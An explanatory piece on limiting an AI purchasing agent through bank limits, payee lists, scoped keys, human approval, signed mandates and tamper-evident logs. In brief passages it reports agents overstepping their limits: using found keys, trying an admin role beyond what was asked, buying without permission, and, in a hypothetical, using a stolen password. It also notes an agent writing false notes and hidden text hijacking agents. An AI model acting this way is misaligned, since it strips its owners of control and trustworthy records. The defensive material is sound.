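An insurer that covers an AI agent's purchases will want to know what enforces the company's limits, and in the running example nothing does. The company told its agent to get approval for orders above $10,000 or longer than 12 months, but the agent could still accept any terms through its supplier login and send $250,000 a day with its bank credential. The company could rebuild the agent so that the company's bank, suppliers' portals and staff enforce the limits.

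### An account with little money in it

The company opens a separate bank account for the agent and keeps $20,000 in it. The bank enforces a daily limit of $20,000, and the agent has no access to the main account. An employee reviews the payments at the end of each day and then tops up the balance.

The most money that can leave the account before anyone notices is the daily limit times the number of days between reviews. With the old limit and a review every two days, that is $500,000. With the new limit and a daily review, it is $20,000. But if nobody works at the weekend, three days pass between Friday's review and Monday's, so the daily limit alone would let $60,000 leave. The small balance keeps the maximum at $20,000, provided the bank refuses overdrafts, which Experi-Metal's bank did not.

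This arrangement limits the damage from almost any failure, including a hijacking of the agent, but doesn't make failures rarer. A limit at the bank applies even if the agent misreads its instructions or hidden text overrides them. The limit also helps the company legally, because a bank that breaks a restriction it has accepted generally can't hold the customer to the payment. The arrangement takes some staff time, and the agent will occasionally miss a good purchase because the account has run low.

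Robinhood, an American brokerage that also offers credit cards, launched agent accounts of this kind in May (Robinhood, 2026). A trading agent can use only the money in a dedicated account. A shopping agent gets a virtual card with its own number and spending limit, and cannot see the customer's main card. The customer can disconnect the trading agent or delete the card with one tap. According to Robinhood's help page *Agentic Credit Card*, customers who don't want to approve each purchase must set a monthly limit.

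The help page lists no setting that restricts the card to chosen sellers, so a fraudulent website could still charge it $3 if the customer has turned approvals off. Robinhood also promises that its support staff can review what a customer asked the agent to do. That may be difficult with the card, because Robinhood supplies only the card number, while another firm's agent finds the product and completes the checkout.

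Robinhood's controls reduce losses, but the customer still bears them. The customer assumes "all risk" for the trading agent's orders and is "solely responsible" for card transactions made on their instructions. Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, praises the controls in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, but says regulators still have to agree on who is responsible when an agent fails.

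Companies can model an agent's access on their existing treasury software. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at Truist, told the same conference panel that this software can already make payments over a direct connection to a bank, within set limits and with a record of each payment. A company should ask its bank for such a connection rather than give the agent an employee's password. Banks and card companies are increasingly blocking agents that use customers' own credentials. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan is blocking agents that shop with customers' cards. American Express warned customers in November that agents signing in with customers' credentials might no longer be able to connect, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026).

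### Payees, keys and terms

The bank also holds a list of approved payees with their account numbers and refuses payments from the agent's account to anyone else. If hidden text tricks the agent into buying a $3 licence from a fraudster, the bank blocks the payment even though the price is far below every limit. New suppliers must wait for finance staff to check them, and only those staff can edit the list. The list does not protect the company from a dishonest supplier that is on it, such as one that delivers most of an order and keeps all the money.

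The agent needs keys for supplier portals and other services. Each key should work for one service and one task, and expire soon after the task is due to finish. PocketOS lost its database because its agent found a powerful key in an unrelated file; it could not have used an expired key. Short-lived keys make long tasks fail more often, and somebody has to maintain the system that issues them.

The agent must not be able to expand its own access. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company in which someone asked its model, Claude, to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automated check caught the mismatch.

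None of the payment controls would have prevented the $180,000 contract, because an agent can promise money that isn't in its account. The most important restriction is therefore on the supplier login. The agent's login lets it search, request quotes and fill a basket, while an employee with a different login accepts the terms. If a supplier's portal doesn't offer restricted logins, the agent can prepare the order elsewhere and an employee can enter it.

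This takes an employee's time whenever a supplier has new terms. The company can reduce the work by negotiating one general agreement with each regular supplier, so that the agent's small orders need no further terms. The company should also watch for commitments that don't look like contracts, such as a free trial that turns into a paid subscription.

A restricted login helps the company in a dispute, because a supplier can hardly argue that a login for requesting quotes made the agent appear to have authority to sign a three-year contract.

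### When a person must approve

In the rebuilt system, orders below $1,000 from approved suppliers need no approval. One employee approves orders from $1,000 to $10,000, and two approve any commitment above $10,000 or longer than 12 months. A fixed-rule program, rather than the agent, determines which orders need approval. OpenAI's Operator bought eggs without permission because its safeguard apparently relied on the model to determine when approval was needed.

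The thresholds have to apply to the whole commitment. If a supplier offered the three-year contract at $5,000 a month, each payment would be half the $10,000 limit, but the total would still be $180,000. The program should also add up recent orders from the same supplier, or the agent could split a large order into small ones.

Dual control requires two employees, each with their own password, to approve a large order. Choice Escrow refused dual control, which helped its bank win the case. The agent must have neither password. A second AI agent is a poor substitute for a second employee, as Anthropic found when it put one AI in charge of another in its office shop. Dual control takes little time if large orders are rare. A company with five a month would spend 100 minutes on them if each approver took ten minutes per order. The control fails when one employee borrows a colleague's password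 to get an order through during the holidays.

When a supplier appears to have changed its bank details, an employee calls the supplier to confirm, using the number already on file rather than the one on the invoice. A false invoice then can't redirect a payment unless the attacker has also changed the number on file or controls the supplier's phone. The call may delay a payment by a day.

Approval should cover one exact purchase. The approval program calculates a code from the payee's account number, the amount, the contract's length and the text of its terms, and the payment system calculates the code again before it releases the money. If the agent has changed any of these after approval, the codes won't match and the payment system will block the payment. This works only if the approvers see the real order. If the agent writes the summary on their screen, it can leave out the second and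 third years of a three-year contract, so the approval program should take the order's details directly from the supplier's document.

### How carefully people read the requests

The evidence on human approval is discouraging. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, used to ask its users before it ran most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to the requests. Users approve 97% of the requests. That figure proves little by itself, because most of the commands are probably safe, so Anthropic also commissioned an experiment.

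A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one approval request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, a separate program that reviews each action, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

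The testers refused only six commands that the automated check allowed, so human review added very little. Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since customers get more work from an agent that doesn't stop to ask. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, whereas a finance manager may read a $60,000 payment more carefully than a programmer reads a command. But the decline over a session probably applies to any job where people approve many similar requests. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

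Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual requests. Some of these rejections are surely matters of taste, but the difference suggests that approvers should see a few complete purchase proposals, with the total cost and length at the top, instead of a request for every click. An automated check could screen the smaller orders.

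People who receive too many approval requests also switch them off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all approvals. The company should therefore let only an administrator change the thresholds, and have someone review each change.

### What a signed mandate proves

The approval code helps only inside the company. A supplier or card company needs evidence it can check for itself, which Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to provide. The protocol uses mandates, digital records of what someone has authorised. The user signs a mandate with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the record.

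In the first version of AP2, a purchase works as follows when the user is present:

1. The user tells a shopping agent what to buy. The agent writes an intent mandate describing its understanding of the request, and the user confirms it.
2. The merchant receives the intent mandate, puts together an order with a final price, and signs it as a promise to supply those goods.
3. The agent asks the user's credentials provider, such as a digital wallet, how the user can pay, and the user picks a method.
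4. The user reviews the final order on a trusted screen and signs it with a key that is usually stored on their own device. The result is a cart mandate.
5. A payment mandate, linked to the same order, informs the card network and the card's issuer that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present.
6. The merchant's payment processor gets the payment details from the credentials provider, takes the money and sends out receipts.

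A user who will be away signs the intent mandate in advance, and the agent completes the purchase later. A merchant that finds the mandate too vague can require the user to come back. For example, someone might authorise an agent to spend up to $1,000 on two concert tickets near the stage. If three groups of seats fit that description, the merchant can ask the user to choose.

The newer version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides mandates into checkout mandates, which cover what the agent may buy, and payment mandates, which cover what it may pay. Either kind can be open, setting limits, or closed, describing one exact purchase. For a purchase in the user's absence, the user normally signs the open mandates and the agent signs the closed ones with its own key. The merchant must check that the order satisfies every limit in the open mandate, and the credentials provider must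 do the same for the payment. Fixed-rule code has to make these checks so that nobody can manipulate an AI model into approving an order.

The company in the running example could sign an open mandate, expiring on Friday, to buy software for no more than $10,000 in total, with a contract term of up to 12 months. AP2 allows participants to define new kinds of limit, but the supplier's system would need to be able to check a limit on contract length.

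A valid signature proves that somebody with the key approved the record and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the signer read it or that the agent understood what the signer wanted. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of a family holiday with a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is authorised and every seller delivers what the agent ordered, but the family doesn't get the holiday it asked for.

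Visa (2026) gave 22 AI models 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television or a laptop for a customer whose needs they had to discover by asking questions. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, and the best model failed 17.8%. In more than half of the failed runs, or more than a fifth of all runs, the model bought something that didn't meet the customer's requirements. A company with precise specifications would probably do better, but a price limit alone doesn't stop an agent from buying the wrong product.

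Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, makes a different objection, that the firms involved in a purchase may each keep accurate records, none of which connects the charge to the task. Suppose someone tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop has the order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge. AP2 helps pass the evidence between these firms, but does not decide who bears the loss or how long each firm must keep its records.

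Luitel is right about liability and record-keeping, which AP2 leaves to others. But the article's title, which calls Google's tracking "no help" with an unapproved purchase, goes too far. Under the newer version of AP2, a merchant that follows the rules must reject an order that breaks a signed limit, so AP2 can stop some unwanted purchases. It can't stop them if the agent buys through an ordinary login at a shop that doesn't use AP2, or if the mandate misstates what the user wanted.

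A mandate could help either side in a dispute. A supplier that received the company's $10,000 mandate and still accepted a $180,000 order could hardly deny knowing the limit. But if an authorised employee signed a cart mandate for the full three years, the supplier would have strong proof that the company agreed. The protocol's designers list both situations in a table of possible disputes. The table is only a guide, and each payment network sets its own liability rules.

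### American Express's cover for agents' mistakes

American Express has promised to bear some of these losses. In April 2026, it announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, a plan to protect customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error. Gebb, an American Express executive, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that nobody has yet worked out how to deal with cases where the agent has made a mistake but neither the customer nor the merchant has.

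American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the main conditions:

- The customer must have a credit card issued in the United States by one of two American Express companies.
- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer kit.
- American Express must have received the customer's authenticated purchase intent from the agent, and the purchase must deviate from it.
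- The customer must first try to return the purchase, where that is possible.

The cover would include the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. American Express can change the terms at any time and may refuse claims that rest on subjective requests, such as one for the "best" product. A customer therefore has good reason to give exact limits, such as "no more than $10,000 and no longer than 12 months", which are easier to check against a purchase than "good value".

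American Express described the protection as something it would offer in the future. In November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* called American Express the only card provider offering such protection, but the published evidence did not yet show that it was available. In October, American Express had still not published the full terms or the list of registered agents, according to Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese news site.

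American Express published a method for recording a customer's intent that month. The customer confirms the agent's version of the request, including any price limit, preferred merchants and expiry date. American Express's system then creates a proof of intent, which the agent exchanges for a payment credential with a restricted purpose. The agent never uses the real card number. The card's issuer can see the authorised intent before the agent completes the purchase (Zerucha, 2026, *AMEX, Marqeta, Visa, PayPal Among Giants Announcing Fintech Products And Partnerships*). The issuer could then refuse a purchase outside the limits, which is better than refunding it later.

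Even if the cover were available, it would help little in the $180,000 example. It would not apply if the agent paid by bank transfer. If the agent used an eligible card, the company might recover the first $60,000, but the remaining $120,000 would be harder to claim because it had not yet been charged to the card. The published conditions don't make clear whether every corporate card qualifies.

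### A log that the agent cannot rewrite

In a dispute, the company will need to prove what it told the agent and what the agent did. For each task, the audit log should contain the original request, the limits in force, the web pages and invoices the agent read, every action it took, the exact terms of any order, and the name of each approver. The programs that carry out the actions should write these entries, because an agent can write false notes, as Anthropic's shopkeeping agent did.

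The log must be in a system where the agent can't edit or delete anything. To make tampering visible, the system can add a code to each entry, calculated from the entry before it. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to recalculate every later code to hide the change. An administrator with full control of the system could still do that, so the company should send the latest code to its auditor every day. A rewritten log would no longer match the codes the auditor holds.

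A complete log costs little to store, but it contains confidential information that the company must protect. It can also help the supplier in a dispute. If the agent read a clause in the supplier's terms, the log will prove it, and a court might treat the company as knowing about the clause. That risk is a reason to review the log, but the company still needs a complete one because it relies on the same entries to show that hidden text misled its agent.

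The company's log covers only its own side of a purchase. Luitel suggests giving each task a random reference number that also appears in the records of the shop and the payment service. In related work, Mastercard and Google have introduced Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a way for the parties to a payment to see what a consumer authorised.

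Official guidance is less advanced. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper on verifying an agent's authority, tracing that authority to a person and keeping records that others can check. According to Luitel, it initially covers agents operating inside an organisation and excludes those from untrusted outside sources. The project may therefore help the company control its own systems before it helps a supplier that receives an order from an unfamiliar agent. The AI AGENT Act, the Senate bill on consumer agents, would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying delegated authority and keeping auditable records.

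### Switching the agent off

Turning off the agent in its own app may not end its access. Many websites issue an access token that lets software use an account without the password, and the token may still work weeks after the user approved it. The company should therefore withdraw access at the bank and at each supplier, end any open sessions, and cancel the agent's cards and scheduled payments.

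The company should then prove that the withdrawal worked. An employee can try the old key and save a record of the refusal, together with the bank's confirmation and the time of each step. These records should also give a Wells Fargo customer the proof of withdrawal that the bank's new terms require.

The test takes a few minutes, but only if the company already has a list of every key the agent uses. Without a list, the company may easily miss a supplier account that an employee connected months earlier. The company should practise the procedure in advance and put someone in charge of it at weekends.

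### Telling suppliers about the limits

The company sends each supplier a written notice before the agent's first order. According to the notice, the agent may request quotes and place orders under existing agreements, but cannot accept new terms or commit the company to more than $10,000 or 12 months. Larger orders are valid only with a code from the finance department. The company asks a named person at the supplier to confirm receipt, because a supplier that knows the limits can't claim it believed the agent had authority to exceed them.

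If the supplier signs an agreement to check the code, the company can also argue under section 10(1) of UETA that it may cancel a mistaken order the supplier accepted without checking.

The notice may lead some suppliers to charge more. A supplier that knows the agent can spend $10,000 without a code may quote $9,900 for something worth $7,000. The company can keep its budget for each purchase and its lower internal approval thresholds private. Some suppliers with fully automated portals will ignore the notice or have nobody to confirm it, so the agent shouldn't have a login that can complete orders on those portals.

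The company also has to follow its own notice. If the finance department repeatedly pays for larger orders that arrived without a code, suppliers may reasonably conclude that the code is no longer required.

### The $180,000 contract in the rebuilt system

The agent finds the same software at $60,000 a year for three years and requests a quote. The supplier isn't on the payee list, and the agent's login can't accept its terms. The approval program calculates a total of $180,000 over 36 months, which exceeds both limits, and sends the proposal to two employees. They see the total and the length at the top of the page and reject the proposal, so the company loses a few minutes but owes nothing.

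The outcome is worse if the agent finds the purchasing manager's password in an old file and uses it to accept the contract. The payment still fails, because the supplier isn't on the list and the account holds only $20,000. The bank alerts the finance department the same day, and the company objects before its staff have used the software. The supplier then has little basis for arguing that the company accepted the deal afterwards.

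But the notice may not release the company from the contract. The supplier saw the manager's login and had good reason to think the manager had placed the order, so the limits on the agent would have seemed irrelevant. The company could still owe the $180,000, although it has paid nothing yet and the supplier has had little time to spend money on the order. Requiring the manager to confirm each login on a phone would have made the stolen password useless to the agent.

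The controls can also fail if both employees approve the proposal without reading it. The company then has almost no defence, because its own staff agreed to the contract and the audit log proves it. The supplier can demand the full price, and the agent's developer can point out that the agent stopped and asked for approval, as the company had instructed.
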